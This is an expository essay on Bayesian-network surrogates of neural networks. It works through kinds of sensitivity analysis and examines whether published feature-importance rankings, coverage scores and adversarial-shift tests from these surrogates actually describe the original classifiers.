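# When the sensitivities of a Bayesian-network surrogate describe the neural network it models

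## What a surrogate, a Bayesian network and a sensitivity are

A surrogate is a simpler model that stands in for a trained neural network whose workings are hard to inspect directly. One kind of surrogate is a Bayesian network, a diagram of random variables with a table of probabilities for each. Researchers alter something in the surrogate, measure how much its probabilities change, and treat the result as a fact about the neural network.

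Suppose a safety engineer has to approve an image classifier for a car, a neural network that takes a camera image and outputs a label such as "stop sign". A colleague has built a surrogate of the network, and feature A is the most important feature in the surrogate. If A is also the most important feature in the original network, the engineer should spend the testing budget on images with unusual values of A. Otherwise, the engineer will base the approval on tests that exercise the wrong part of the classifier.

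In *Quantifying the Importance of Latent Features in Neural Networks*, Alshareef, Berthier and colleagues produced a ranking of this kind for six features of an image classifier. They score each feature by measuring the distance between two lists of probabilities. With one choice of distance, feature (1,1) gets the largest weight, 0.192, just ahead of feature (2,1) at 0.182, but (2,1) comes first under four of the ten distances they list. They also write that their scheme does not yet relate the features to the classifier's decisions.

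These features come from inside the network. A neural network computes in layers, each made of units called neurons. In a typical layer, a neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant, and applies a simple function such as max(0, x). The result is the neuron's activation. *Abstraction and Symbolic Execution of Deep Neural Networks with Bayesian Approximation* (Berthier, Alshareef and colleagues, 2021) uses as its running example a small classifier of handwritten digits with 5,408 activations in its first layer, 42 in a later one and 10 outputs, one for each digit.

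Analysts can't read 5,408 numbers at once, so they compress them into hidden features. A hidden feature is a single number computed from one layer's activations, such as the weighted sum that varies most from image to image. Analysts then divide the feature's range into a few intervals, such as "low" and "high", so that a table can list them.

### A Bayesian network with three variables

A Bayesian network consists of a directed graph without cycles, whose nodes are variables, and a probability table for each variable. A variable's parents are the variables with arrows pointing to it. Each variable's table gives the probability of each of its values for every combination of its parents' values.

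In the example chain A → B → Y, A is a hidden feature from an early layer, B is a hidden feature from a later layer, and Y is the label, which is either "stop" or "other". The numbers below are invented.

| Event | Parent's value | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A = high | no parent | 0.4 |
| B = high | A = high | 0.9 |
| B = high | A = low | 0.2 |
| Y = stop | B = high | 0.8 |
| Y = stop | B = low | 0.1 |

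The opposite event in each row has the remaining probability, so A is low with probability 0.6. To get the probability of a full combination of values, multiply one entry from each table:

P(A = high, B = high, Y = stop) = 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.288.

Three two-valued variables have eight combinations, and an unrestricted distribution over them needs seven numbers. The chain needs only five, because it has no arrow from A to Y. *A Primer on Causal Analysis* (Lattimore and Ong, 2018) explains that a missing arrow stands for a conditional independence. Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once the third is known, learning one does not change the probabilities of the other. Here A and Y are independent given B, so learning that A is high should raise an analyst's probability of "stop" only if the analyst does not already know B.

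A query is a probability that an analyst wants from the model, usually given some evidence, meaning the observed values of other variables. With A = high as evidence, Y can be "stop" by way of a high B or a low B:

P(Y = stop | A = high) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73.

The same sum with A = low gives 0.24. With no evidence, the probability of "stop" is 0.4 × 0.73 + 0.6 × 0.24 = 0.436. We can also query the network against the direction of its arrows. Given that the label is "stop", the probability that A was high is 0.4 × 0.73 / 0.436, or about 0.67.

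Lattimore and Ong point out that several graphs can represent the same distribution. The reversed chain Y → B → A, with its tables recalculated, gives the same answer to every query above, as does a graph in which B is the parent of both A and Y. A Bayesian network is therefore causal only if we also assume that each arrow runs from a cause to its effect.

### Changing a table entry

The word "sensitivity" covers at least three calculations on such a network. The oldest measures how much the answer to a query changes when someone changes a number in a table. This matters because table entries come from data or from experts and inevitably contain some inaccuracy, as Renooij and van der Gaag (2008) note in *Evidence and Scenario Sensitivities in Naive Bayesian Classifiers*.

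In the chain, lowering the probability of a high B given a high A from 0.9 to 0.8 reduces the query P(Y = stop | A = high) from 0.73 to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.66. The query therefore changes by 0.7 units per unit of change in the entry. Laskey (2013), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Probability Assessments in Bayesian Networks*, defines sensitivity as this slope, the partial derivative of the query with respect to the entry, and warns that it describes only small changes.

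The warning matters because the slope is often not constant. When the entry also affects how probable the evidence is, the query becomes a ratio of two linear functions of the entry, a curve that Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli (2023), in *The YODO algorithm*, call the sensitivity function. Write t for the probability that A is high. Then

P(A = high | Y = stop) = 0.73t / (0.24 + 0.49t).

The slope is 0.92 at t = 0.4 and 2.5 at t = 0.05. As a rule of thumb, Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli suggest a closer look once the slope reaches one.

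Differences between probabilities are also an awkward unit, since adding 0.02 triples a probability of 0.01 but raises one of 0.50 by only 4%. Many results therefore use log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). Chan and Darwiche (2011), in *When do Numbers Really Matter?*, compare a change from 0.10 to 0.15 with one from 0.40 to 0.45. Both add 0.05, but the first raises the log-odds by 0.462 and the second by only 0.205. Log-odds also make some sensitivities simpler. If t rises from 0.4 to 0.5 on the chain, its log-odds and those of P(A = high | Y = stop) both rise by 0.405.

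Table sensitivities depend on what the analyst has observed. In a small medical network, Laskey asked for the probability of tuberculosis in a patient who had visited Asia and was short of breath. The table for tuberculosis had the largest sensitivity, 1.6, about 18 times the next largest. The table for X-ray results had a sensitivity of zero because nobody had taken an X-ray. Analysts can rarely run the analysis for every possible set of findings. For one real network, *Evidence-invariant Sensitivity Bounds* (2012) counts about 10¹⁴ combinations of observations.

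### Changing the evidence

The observations can also change while the tables stay fixed. Kjærulff (2005), in *Analyses in Bayesian Networks*, treats this as a separate "what if" analysis of what the query would have been if one observation had been different. On the chain, replacing the observation A = high with A = low lowers the probability of "stop" by 0.49, from 0.73 to 0.24.

A related measure, the normalised likelihood, divides the probability of a hypothesis given a piece of evidence by its probability without that evidence. *Cause vs. Effect in Context-Sensitive Prediction of Business Process Instances* (2020) uses this ratio, which is above one when the evidence favours the hypothesis. For the evidence A = high and the label "stop", it is 0.73/0.436, or about 1.7.

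These numbers depend on the whole set of observations, so it is risky to assign them to a variable on its own. Once B is observed, changing A from high to low does not change the probability of "stop". An observation that has no effect on its own can also matter when combined with others. In Kjærulff's example, Sherlock Holmes finds his lawn wet and wonders whether he left the sprinkler on. Before he looks at any lawn, the probability that he did is 0.1, and learning only that a neighbour's lawn is dry leaves it at 0.1. Seeing his own wet lawn raises it to 0.51. Adding the dry lawns of both neighbours, which rule out rain, raises it to 0.9999, so an analyst who tested the neighbours' lawns one at a time would have wrongly discarded them.

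### Setting a variable

An intervention forces a variable to take a value. *Testing Identifiability of Causal Effects* (Galles and Pearl, 2013) describes how to compute its effect in a causal Bayesian network by deleting the arrows into that variable, dropping its table from the product, fixing its value and leaving every other table unchanged. On the chain, setting B to high removes the table for B and gives 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.8, so the probability of "stop" is 0.8 whatever the value of A. Setting B to low gives 0.1, so the sensitivity of the label to an intervention on B is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7.

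Which feature matters most for P(Y = stop) when there is no evidence depends on what the engineer changes. If the engineer changes single table entries, A matters most, because the query moves by 0.49 per unit of change in A's entry, against 0.42 and 0.28 for the two entries of B. If the engineer sets each feature to low and then to high, B matters most, moving the query by 0.70 against 0.49 for A. Both rankings are calculated correctly from the same five numbers, so a report that "feature A matters most" is incomplete unless it includes the change that produced the ranking.

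On this chain, observing B and setting B happen to give the same probabilities for Y, but in general they don't. Galles and Pearl use the example of a garden in which the season affects both the rain and the sprinkler. Someone who sees the sprinkler running can infer that the season is dry and that it probably has not rained. Someone who turns the sprinkler on can infer neither, because the season didn't cause it to run. Observing a variable gives information about its causes, and through them about their other effects. Setting the variable gives no such information, because its usual causes no longer determine its value. In the extreme case, two variables share a cause but neither influences the other, so observing one changes the probabilities of the other, while setting it leaves them unchanged. *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) includes a machine-checked proof of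 this case.

Something similar happens in an image classifier. The input image determines every activation, so on images where A is high, many activations that the surrogate leaves out also tend to take particular values, and some of those affect the label. Observing a high A therefore gives information about all of these activations, while forcing A to be high in the original network with the rest of its layer held fixed does not. The effect of setting a variable also depends on the direction of the arrows. In the reversed chain Y → B → A, which gives the same answer to every observational query, setting B has no effect on Y.

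### Four views on when to believe the surrogate

Published rankings do not always fit one of these three calculations. Alshareef and colleagues write that they cannot apply traditional sensitivity analysis directly. Instead, they move a feature's value into a neighbouring interval and measure how much the probability of the whole combination of feature values changes. This method is closest to changing the evidence, but it does not include a query about the label. Researchers hold four main positions on what would justify applying any such number to the original network.

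- The surrogate's sensitivities already show what the original network relies on. Alshareef and colleagues work on this assumption, and Alshareef (2023), in *A Semantic Testing Approach for Deep Neural Networks Using Bayesian Network Abstraction*, defends it with a surrogate that also predicts labels, whose accuracy changes by different amounts when she perturbs different features.
- The sensitivities deserve trust only once someone has put a bound on the surrogate's error. This position draws on Chan and Darwiche and on Renooij and van der Gaag, who worked out how inaccurate tables affect queries in Bayesian networks generally, without neural networks in mind.
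- The two models must respond alike when an analyst perturbs both in the same way, which makes intervention on the original network part of the test. Researchers on causal abstraction, Atticus Geiger among them, take this line.
- In high-stakes decisions people should not lean on a surrogate's explanation of an opaque model, and should use a model that is interpretable to begin with. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin is the best-known advocate of this view.

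## How a Bayesian network is built from a neural network

All four views start from a finished surrogate, but what its sensitivities can mean depends on how researchers built it, especially on what they left out. Berthier and colleagues developed the construction behind Alshareef's rankings. It takes a trained classifier and a dataset and produces a Bayesian network whose variables are hidden features.

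### From activations to probability tables

The method applies to sequential neural networks, in which each layer receives input only from the one before it. The analyst first chooses which layers to represent in the Bayesian network, and may skip some. In tests on two small digit classifiers, Berthier and colleagues used only the last two layers.

Next, the analyst runs the training images through the network and records the value of every neuron in the chosen layers, before the activation function. Each image is now a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. Principal component analysis finds the direction in which these points are most spread out, then the direction of greatest spread at right angles to the first, and so on. An image's value on a feature is its coordinate along one of these directions:

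feature value = w₁(h₁ − μ₁) + w₂(h₂ − μ₂) + … + wₙ(hₙ − μₙ),

where the h's are the neuron values for that image, the μ's are their averages over the training set, and the w's define the direction. Independent component analysis, the main alternative, looks for directions whose coordinates are as statistically independent as possible. Neither technique takes account of the labels or of what later layers do with the activations. A direction with a large spread may have no effect on the output, and one with a small spread may decide it.

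The analyst then cuts each feature into intervals. The intervals can have equal widths or hold equal numbers of training images. The analyst can also estimate the density of the values and cut where it crosses a chosen threshold or dips sharply. Some versions add an interval at each end, beyond any value in the training set. Any choice of cuts discards information. For example, a single cut at 5 makes 4.9 and 5.1 count as different values but 5.1 and 50 count as the same.

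The analyst needs no data to draw the arrows, because every feature of a chosen layer gets an arrow from every feature of the previous chosen layer. Two quite different networks therefore get the same graph if the analyst extracts the same number of features from each.

Only the tables remain, and the analyst fills them by counting. For a feature f with interval k, and a combination r of its parents' intervals,

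P(f = k | parents = r) = (images with f = k and parents = r) / (images with parents = r).

Alshareef illustrates the result with three layers of a digit classifier, three features per layer and three intervals per feature, numbered 0, 1 and 2. One image might turn into these nine numbers:

| Layer | Intervals of its three features | Row that the image uses in each table |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 2, 1 | no parents |
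| Second | 1, 1, 2 | 1, 2, 1 |
| Third | 0, 2, 1 | 1, 1, 2 |

As the analyst fills the tables, this image adds one to a count in each of them. In the table for the third layer's first feature, for example, it adds one to the count for interval 0 in row (1, 1, 2). That table has 27 rows, one for each combination of its three parents' intervals, since each parent has three. In Alshareef's example, the probabilities in row (0, 0, 0) are 0.30, 0.02 and 0.68. Once the tables are complete, the probability of the image is the product of nine entries, one from each table. Any other image with the same nine interval numbers gets the same probability, however different it looks.

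The nine tables have 495 entries in total, far fewer than the 19,683 possible combinations of intervals. But the size of each table grows exponentially with the number of parents. Ten parents with five intervals each would require almost ten million rows, so most rows would have few or no matching images. For a row with no images, the formula divides zero by zero, so the software has to fill the row by some convention.

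### What the graph assumes

The missing arrows represent two assumptions. The first is that the features of one layer are independent, given the intervals of the previous chosen layer. The second is that earlier layers affect later ones only through the extracted features. Both would be true if the surrogate kept every activation exactly, because in a sequential network the activations of one layer determine those of the next. They can fail because the surrogate keeps only coarse intervals for a few features.

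In an invented example, an early layer contains two quantities, A and C. Each is +1 or −1, and all four combinations are equally common. The analyst extracts A but not C. The next layer computes B₁ = C and B₂ = A × C, and the analyst extracts both. On images with A = +1, B₁ and B₂ are always equal. Each is +1 on half of those images, so the surrogate multiplies 0.5 by 0.5 and gives the combination B₁ = +1, B₂ = −1 a probability of 0.25, although its true frequency on those images is zero. This error can occur even with principal component analysis, which guarantees that a layer's features are uncorrelated over the whole dataset. B₁ and B₂ meet that condition, since they agree on half of all images and disagree on the other half.

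The second assumption can make the surrogate miss a dependence completely. Suppose the network outputs "stop" exactly when C = +1, and the analyst extracts A and B₂ but not B₁. A and B₂ together determine the label, because their product is C. But the surrogate is the chain A → B₂ → Y, and "stop" is equally common for both values of B₂, so neither feature affects the label in the surrogate.

An assumption of this kind is easy to mistake for a finding. In one test, Alshareef moved a first-layer feature into neighbouring intervals throughout the dataset and refilled the tables. Some tables in the first two layers changed, but none in the third. The third layer's tables would stay the same for any network, because they come from counting second- and third-layer intervals, which she had not altered. Alshareef, however, attributes the result to the structure of the original network.

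### What Lemma 1 guarantees

Berthier and colleagues give one formal guarantee, Lemma 1, that every input in the dataset has a probability greater than zero in the surrogate. They state it without proof, but it holds because each image adds one to every count used to compute its own probability. In a dataset of N images, each probability-table entry used for an image is therefore at least 1/N, so with nine features the image's probability is at least 1/N⁹. For 60,000 images, this bound is about 10⁻⁴³.

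This argument uses no property of the neural network. It works just as well for a network with random weights or a surrogate without arrows. The lemma's conclusion holds even for an uninformative surrogate that gives every combination of intervals the same probability.

The lemma also does not concern outputs. Alshareef's nine-feature surrogate has no variable for the label, so swapping two of the network's output labels would change none of its table entries. To make predictions, Alshareef adds a tenth variable for the label, whose parents are either the features of the deepest chosen layer or all nine features. She fills its table by counting the true labels of the training images rather than the labels that the network gives them. Strictly speaking, the extended surrogate is therefore a second classifier built on the network's features. An accurate network's labels differ from the true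 labels only on the few images it gets wrong, but those are the images a safety engineer cares about most.

The lemma applies only to images as they are in the dataset, so it also doesn't cover the effects of changes, which sensitivities measure.

### What its designers use it for

Berthier and colleagues propose three uses for the Bayesian network. The first is inference, with queries that run along the arrows or against them. They call queries along the arrows "causal reasoning", although both kinds of query use only observations.

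The second use is monitoring a network in operation. To detect a shift in the data, the analyst keeps the same graph, fills a second set of tables from recent inputs, and compares the two sets. To detect a single unusual input, the monitor checks whether the input's probability is zero. The probability is zero whenever one of the input's features falls in an interval that no training image reached, or in one that never occurred with the same parent intervals in training. By Lemma 1, the monitor never flags a training image, but it can miss unusual inputs. In the invented example, an input with A = +1, B₁ = +1 and B₂ = −1 would pass, although this combination never occurred in training.

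Test coverage is the third use, and the only one that Berthier and colleagues evaluated experimentally. Their first score is the share of a feature's intervals that occur with at least a small probability in a set of test images, averaged over all features. A second score does much the same for the entries of the conditional tables. In their example, four features have tables of eight entries each, and two of the tables contain one zero each, so the score is (1 + 1 + 7/8 + 7/8)/4, or about 94%.

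A program then tries to raise the score by picking a rare interval, finding an existing image whose feature value is close to it, and solving a linear optimisation problem for the smallest pixel change that would move the feature into the interval. The new image often missed the interval because the linear constraints only approximate the network. Across several hundred runs, between 10% and 60% of the attempts yielded a new test image. Some of these were adversarial examples, images very close to the original that the network labels differently. Most of the adversarial examples came from runs that included the extra intervals beyond the training data.

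These results are good evidence that the surrogate helps to find tests, but much weaker evidence that its probabilities are right, because the program runs every new image through the original network. If the surrogate suggests a useless target, the tester loses some time. Someone who reads the surrogate's sensitivities usually has no such check against the original network.

### Surrogates for a single prediction

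Other researchers build a new Bayesian network for each prediction they want to explain. They use only the neural network's inputs and outputs, and an algorithm chooses the arrows.

Vu and Thai (2020), in *PGM-Explainer*, do this for graph neural networks, which take a graph as input, such as a set of traders linked by the ratings they give each other, and predict a label for each node or for the whole graph. The method has three steps:

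1. It picks nodes at random, replaces their features with the average over all nodes, and runs the network on the altered graph. It repeats this several hundred or several thousand times. Each time it records which nodes it altered and which predictions changed significantly.
2. It uses statistical tests on pairs of variables to discard those that appear irrelevant to the target prediction.
3. It searches for the graph with the best score, which is the log-likelihood of the data minus (log n)/2 for each free parameter, where n is the number of samples.

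In the paper's example, the surrogate gives a node's predicted role a probability of 47.2%, which rises to 65.8% once the state of a neighbouring node is known. How to interpret such a number depends on the task. When the network labels a whole graph, each node's variable records only whether the program altered that node. The program chooses at random whether to alter each node, so a difference in the target's probability estimates the effect of the alteration on the original network, as in a randomised experiment. When the network labels individual nodes, the variable also records whether the prediction for that node changed. The 65.8% comes from a node-labelling task, so it reflects both the effect of altering the neighbour and what the neighbour's own prediction indicates about the rest of the graph.

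Beyond Lemma 1, Vu and Thai prove that their second step keeps every variable in the target's Markov blanket, the smallest set of variables that, once known, makes all others irrelevant to the target. They also prove that the third step finds a graph with the right independences, given enough samples. Both results assume that some Bayesian network represents exactly the independences in the data. That assumption excludes cases like B₂ = A × C, in which two variables jointly determine a third but each alone is uninformative about it, so tests on pairs would discard both.

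In experiments on six artificial datasets, PGM-Explainer identified the nodes that determined the true label with an accuracy of 0.88 to 0.97. On the dataset that Vu and Thai designed so that no single neighbour reveals a node's role, its accuracy was 0.95, against 0.74 and 0.61 for two rival methods. Vu and Thai observe that the neural network could sometimes predict the label without using all the nodes that determined it, so the score partly measures agreement with the dataset rather than with the neural network. The score also depends only on which nodes appear in the explanation, not on the probabilities.

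*An Interpretable Probabilistic Approach for Demystifying Black-box Predictive Models* (Moreira, Chou and colleagues, 2020) applies a similar idea to tabular data such as medical records. Its method, LINDA-BN, takes one input whose features lie between 0 and 1 and generates 300 variations by changing each feature by up to 0.1 in either direction. It records the network's output for each variation, divides the values of each continuous feature into quarters, and searches for a graph that scores well. If the graph has more than ten variables, LINDA-BN shows the user only the Markov blanket of the predicted class.

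The search can place an arrow from the class to a feature, even though the neural network computes the class from the features. Moreira and colleagues warn that such an arrow does not imply a causal effect. Berthier and colleagues' construction avoids this problem because its arrows always follow the order of the layers. The direction matters for interventions, as it does in the reversed chain Y → B → A.

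LINDA-BN also reports how far to trust a prediction. A prediction falls under the "high confidence" rule if the class has a probability close to one and the features point to it. On a diabetes dataset, where the neural network was 73.8% accurate, this rule covered 87% of correct positive predictions and 91% of correct negative ones in the training set, but also 76% of false positives and 74% of false negatives. The surrogate's probability measures how stable the neural network's output is near one input, and a stable output can still be wrong. The probability also depends on how much the input is varied. With very small changes, 92% of the points fell under "high confidence", but when the changes reached half of the features' range, almost 80% fell under a rule for uncertain predictions.

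### Surrogates of language models

Researchers mostly use graphical surrogates of language models to control the text rather than to explain it. The usual choice is a hidden Markov model, a Bayesian network in which a chain of hidden states produces one token (a word or part of a word) per state. *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025) gives the size of its tables as h² + hV + h entries, where h is the number of states and V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. With 1,000 states and 50,000 tokens, that is about 51 million entries. Researchers use these models because they can quickly compute quantities that are intractable for the language model itself, such as the probability that a required keyword will appear later in the text.

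The hidden states are learned during fitting and do not correspond to any activation in the language model. The surrogate can therefore match the language model only in its outputs, and even that is difficult. *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) reports that a hidden Markov model trained to imitate GPT2-large failed to capture how the continuation depends on the preceding text.

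In *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026) come closer to the approach of Berthier and colleagues, because their variables come from inside the network. They study GPT-2 Medium, a small language model from 2019. A sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a fixed list, extracts 256 features from layer 12. They keep the 64 that are active most often and fit a graph without cycles in which each feature is approximately a weighted sum of its parents. The graph therefore has weights on its arrows instead of probability tables. They fit one graph for each of three reasoning benchmarks, using 300 examples per graph, and each graph has between 226 and 260 arrows.

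All 64 features come from the same layer. An arrow from one to another summarises which features tend to be active together. It cannot represent a step in the network's computation at that layer, because the network computes all the features at the same time from the same activations.

To test whether the graph is causal, Meherab and colleagues set a feature to zero and measure how much its children change. They compare 20 features that have many outgoing arrows with 20 random ones, and report an average ratio of 5.65, against 1.03 when both groups are random. But they compute the change from the fitted weights, without running GPT-2 again. In a linear model, setting feature i to zero changes its child j by the weight of the arrow times the value of i. The measured effect is the average size of the feature's outgoing weights multiplied by its total activation, so it is zero for features with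 no outgoing arrows, which include many of the random ones. One would therefore expect a high ratio when comparing well-connected features with poorly connected ones, whether or not GPT-2 would respond in the same way.

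## The view that the surrogate's sensitivities show what the network relies on

Alshareef and colleagues developed their importance scores to help people test neural networks. Software testers often measure progress by the share of a program's statements that their tests have executed. Researchers adapted this idea to neural networks as neuron coverage, which counts the neurons that at least one test image activates. *Weight-based Semantic Testing Approach for Deep Neural Networks* (Alshareef, Berthier and colleagues, 2023) gives several reasons to distrust that count. High neuron coverage is easy to reach. Earlier work cited in the paper found no correlation between a test set's coverage and the number of natural images in it that the network misclassified. Counting neurons one at a time also ignores how the activations of one layer depend on those of the layer before. In her thesis, Alshareef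 adds that a test that executes a new statement exercises new functionality, but one that activates a new neuron may not, because the meaning may lie in the pattern across the whole layer.

A surrogate made of hidden features partly answers these objections, because its features draw on whole layers and its tables link one layer to the next. The surrogate is also small enough for an analyst to perturb every feature in turn. The two image classifiers in the main 2022 experiments have about 312,000 and 890,000 parameters, while their surrogates have nine variables. This compression is more reasonable because images and other high-dimensional data tend to lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions. Working with features also lets the analyst simulate a change in the data without deciding what the changed images would look like.

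Adversarial examples provide a more specific argument. Alshareef and colleagues cite research that attributes the success of these attacks to distortions of the network's hidden features. If that is right, a model of the features' normal values should detect an attack, and testers should concentrate on the features whose distortion matters most. Alshareef and colleagues define a feature's importance as its influence on the classifier's decision, and they write that perturbing the surrogate "reflects the ground truth of the neural networks' behaviour" under attack.

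### Algorithm 1

Their Algorithm 1 needs a finished surrogate, a sample of training images and a way to measure the distance between two lists of numbers.

1. Run each image through the network and convert its feature values into interval numbers.
2. Compute the probability of each image's combination of intervals in the surrogate. The results form the reference vector, with one probability per image.
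3. Pick a feature and move it into a neighbouring interval in every image. If there are two neighbours, choose one at random. Leave the other features alone.
4. Compute the probabilities of the altered combinations, using the same tables as before.
5. Measure the distance between the new vector and the reference vector, then repeat from step 3 for the next feature.

For instance, when the analyst moves the third feature, an image with the intervals (4, 7, 1, 9) becomes either (4, 7, 0, 9) or (4, 7, 2, 9). Alshareef repeats the moves ten times to even out the random choices. Twenty or thirty repetitions gave much the same distances, so the random choices have little effect on the scores.

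Features A and B from the stop-sign chain illustrate what the procedure computes. Suppose 100 images match the chain's tables exactly. Each feature has only two intervals, so each move swaps "high" and "low".

| A, B | Images | Reference probability | After moving A | After moving B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high, high | 36 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| high, low | 4 | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| low, high | 12 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
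| low, low | 48 | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.12 |

If the distance is the sum of the absolute changes over all 100 images, A and B tie at 34.4. If it is the square root of the sum of squared changes, A is higher, at 3.58 against 3.45 for B. Neither calculation uses the label Y.

A feature scores highly when moving it turns common combinations into rare ones, or the reverse. The score depends partly on how closely the feature is tied to its neighbours in the surrogate, the kind of dependence that neuron counts don't capture. But it also depends on how the analyst cut the feature into intervals. If a feature is independent of all the others and has a single cut at its median, both intervals have a probability of 0.5. Moving the feature then changes no probability, so its distance is zero, even if the network decides every label by that feature alone. If the analyst shifts the cut so that one interval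 holds 90% of the images, every move changes a probability by a factor of nine, and the feature gets a positive score although the network hasn't changed.

### From distances to importance weights

Alshareef and colleagues illustrate the scores on a classifier of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The surrogate covers three layers with two features each, and feature (2,1) is the second feature of the second layer, because the numbering of features starts at zero. To turn the distances into importance weights that add up to one, they use an exponential formula:

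weight of f = e^(distance of f) / (sum of e^(distance) over all features).

One of their distances is the correlation distance, which is one minus the correlation between the two vectors. For feature (1,1) it is 0.448, and e^0.448 is 1.565. The six exponentials add up to 8.156, so the weight is 1.565/8.156, or 0.192.

In the 2023 paper, Alshareef and colleagues drop the exponential and divide each distance by the sum of all the distances. The table shows the results of both formulas for two of the published sets of distances.

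| Feature | Correlation distance | Exponential weight | Weight by division | Sum of absolute changes | Exponential weight | Weight by division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0) | 0.142 | 0.141 | 0.079 | 150 | 0.000 | 0.085 |
| (1,1) | 0.448 | 0.192 | 0.248 | 340 | 0.000 | 0.193 |
| (2,0) | 0.332 | 0.171 | 0.184 | 325 | 0.000 | 0.184 |
| (2,1) | 0.395 | 0.182 | 0.219 | 360 | 1.000 | 0.204 |
| (3,0) | 0.170 | 0.145 | 0.094 | 276 | 0.000 | 0.156 |
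| (3,1) | 0.318 | 0.169 | 0.176 | 315 | 0.000 | 0.178 |

The most important feature is (1,1) by correlation distance and (2,1) by the sum of absolute changes. Of the ten published distances, six rank (1,1) first and four rank (2,1) first, but this count is misleading because some of the distances always rank the features identically. The mean absolute change is just the sum of absolute changes divided by the number of entries, and four other distances, including the mean squared error and its square root, always give the same ranking as one another. Counting each of these groups once leaves six distinct measures, of which three rank (1,1) first and three rank (2,1) first.

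The bottom of the ranking is steadier than the top. Feature (1,0) comes last under nine of the ten distances and fourth under the other, the largest single change. An engineer could therefore say with some confidence that (1,0) has a low score on this surrogate, but not which feature has the highest.

Larger surrogates have the same problem. In Alshareef's thesis, the top-ranked feature in a nine-feature surrogate of a bigger digit classifier depends on the measure used. It is (2,1) by the sum of absolute changes, (3,0) by the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is based on entropy, and (1,0) by correlation distance. These three features come from three different layers. The weights are also close together. Those from the sum of absolute changes run from 0.099 to 0.117, while nine equal weights would be 0.111 each.

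Another problem is that the exponential formula's weights depend on the scale of the changes. The sums of absolute changes for (2,1) and (1,1) differ by 20, and e^20 is about 485 million, so (2,1) gets practically all the weight. Using the mean absolute change instead divides the sums by about 600,000, so all the exponentials are close to one and every feature gets a weight of 0.167. Running the algorithm on twice as many images would double the sums and so change the weights, even with the same network and surrogate.

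Dividing by the sum removes this dependence because any common factor cancels, but the weights still depend on the choice of distance. By division, the weight of feature (1,0) is 0.119 with the root mean squared error and 0.083 with the mean squared error, although both rank the features identically. Alshareef's thesis defines the weights by division but illustrates them with 0.192 and 0.182, which come from the exponential formula. Division gives 0.248 and 0.219.

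### Whether the surrogate registers an attack

If the surrogate captures the features that matter, adversarial images should have noticeably different probabilities from the originals. Alshareef and colleagues allow for the probabilities to be lower or higher, since an attack might produce an unusual combination of feature values or one that fits the training data suspiciously well.

They tested this on two classifiers. One recognises MNIST digits with 99.38% accuracy, and the other sorts the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10 into ten classes with 81.00% accuracy. They took three layers from each classifier and three features from each layer, and filled the surrogate's tables using 20,000 training images. They varied the method of extracting features, the number of intervals (five or ten), and whether the intervals had equal widths or held equal numbers of images.

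They then ran six attacks on each classifier, using two versions each of two algorithms and one version each of two others. The fast gradient sign method changes every pixel by a small step in the direction that increases the network's error. Projected gradient descent takes many such steps while keeping the total change within a limit. The other two algorithms were DeepFool and an attack by Carlini and Wagner. Each attack altered 10,000 validation images, and the researchers measured the distance between the surrogate's probabilities for the original and altered images.

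Every distance plotted in the main text shows a shift for every attack, except in some cases for Carlini and Wagner's. The method of extracting features made no noticeable difference, but the choice of intervals did. On CIFAR-10, for example, they report that the distance based on squared changes detected the shift with five intervals of equal width. This is probably because of how the images are spread over the intervals. Unlike intervals with equal numbers of images, intervals of equal width leave many images in a few crowded intervals with high probabilities, so an image that leaves one of these loses a lot of probability.

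Alshareef and colleagues conclude that the surrogate can detect a shift "where it exists" and treat this as support for the importance scores, but the experiment is too weak for that. Almost any sizeable change to the pixels will move some images into intervals with a different probability, which is enough to raise a distance above zero. They did not test harmless random noise of the same strength, so it is unclear whether the surrogate responds specifically to attacks. They also did not set a threshold and count the attacks it would catch and the false alarms it would raise. The comparison also uses the original version of every attacked image, which a monitor in a car would not have.

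Even a perfect detector would provide little evidence about the ranking. The experiment tests the surrogate with all nine features together, so shuffling the importance weights would not have changed the result. Testing the weights would require comparing them with something that differs from feature to feature, such as how often the network's label changes when that feature does.

### Weights from changed labels

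Alshareef's thesis partly does this. She uses the version of the surrogate that has an extra variable for the label, moves one feature into a neighbouring interval in every image, and counts how often the surrogate's predicted label changes. She then divides each feature's count by the total to get a second kind of importance weight. This weight matches her definition of importance better than the distances do, because it measures the effect on a decision.

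She computed these weights for the same two classifiers, using two features from each of three layers, five intervals per feature, and arrows from all six features to the label.

| Feature | MNIST classifier | CIFAR-10 classifier |
|---|---|---|
| First layer, first feature | 0.214 | 0.173 |
| First layer, second feature | 0.067 | 0.146 |
| Second layer, first feature | 0.160 | 0.135 |
| Second layer, second feature | 0.124 | 0.133 |
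| Third layer, first feature | 0.247 | 0.204 |
| Third layer, second feature | 0.189 | 0.208 |

In the surrogate for the MNIST classifier, moving the top feature changed the predicted label almost four times as often as moving the bottom one. Alshareef takes the differences as validating the idea that features matter to different degrees. They show that the surrogate's predictions depend more on some features than on others, but she did not alter the corresponding activations in the neural network to see whether its label changed too. The differences also don't measure how well the surrogate predicts labels.

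The result also depends on how she drew the arrows. When only the deepest features had arrows to the label, moving an earlier feature changed no predictions. With six parents of five intervals each, the label's table has 5⁶, or 15,625, rows, many of them probably empty. Some of the changed labels may therefore reflect only how the software fills empty rows.

The thesis uses the changed-label weights to choose a distance. A program ranks the features by each distance in turn, adopts the first distance whose ranking matches the one from changed labels, and takes the final importance weights from it. Alshareef prefers distance-based weights for the final step because her coverage scores, like the distances, concern the feature values. In her example, five distances match, but four of them always agree with each other, so there are only two independent matches.

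This procedure gives a reason for choosing one distance over another, which the 2022 paper lacked. It cannot confirm the weights, because the program selects for agreement. Both rankings also come from the same surrogate, with the same features and intervals. If the surrogate left out the feature that the network relies on most, both rankings would omit it and could still match perfectly.

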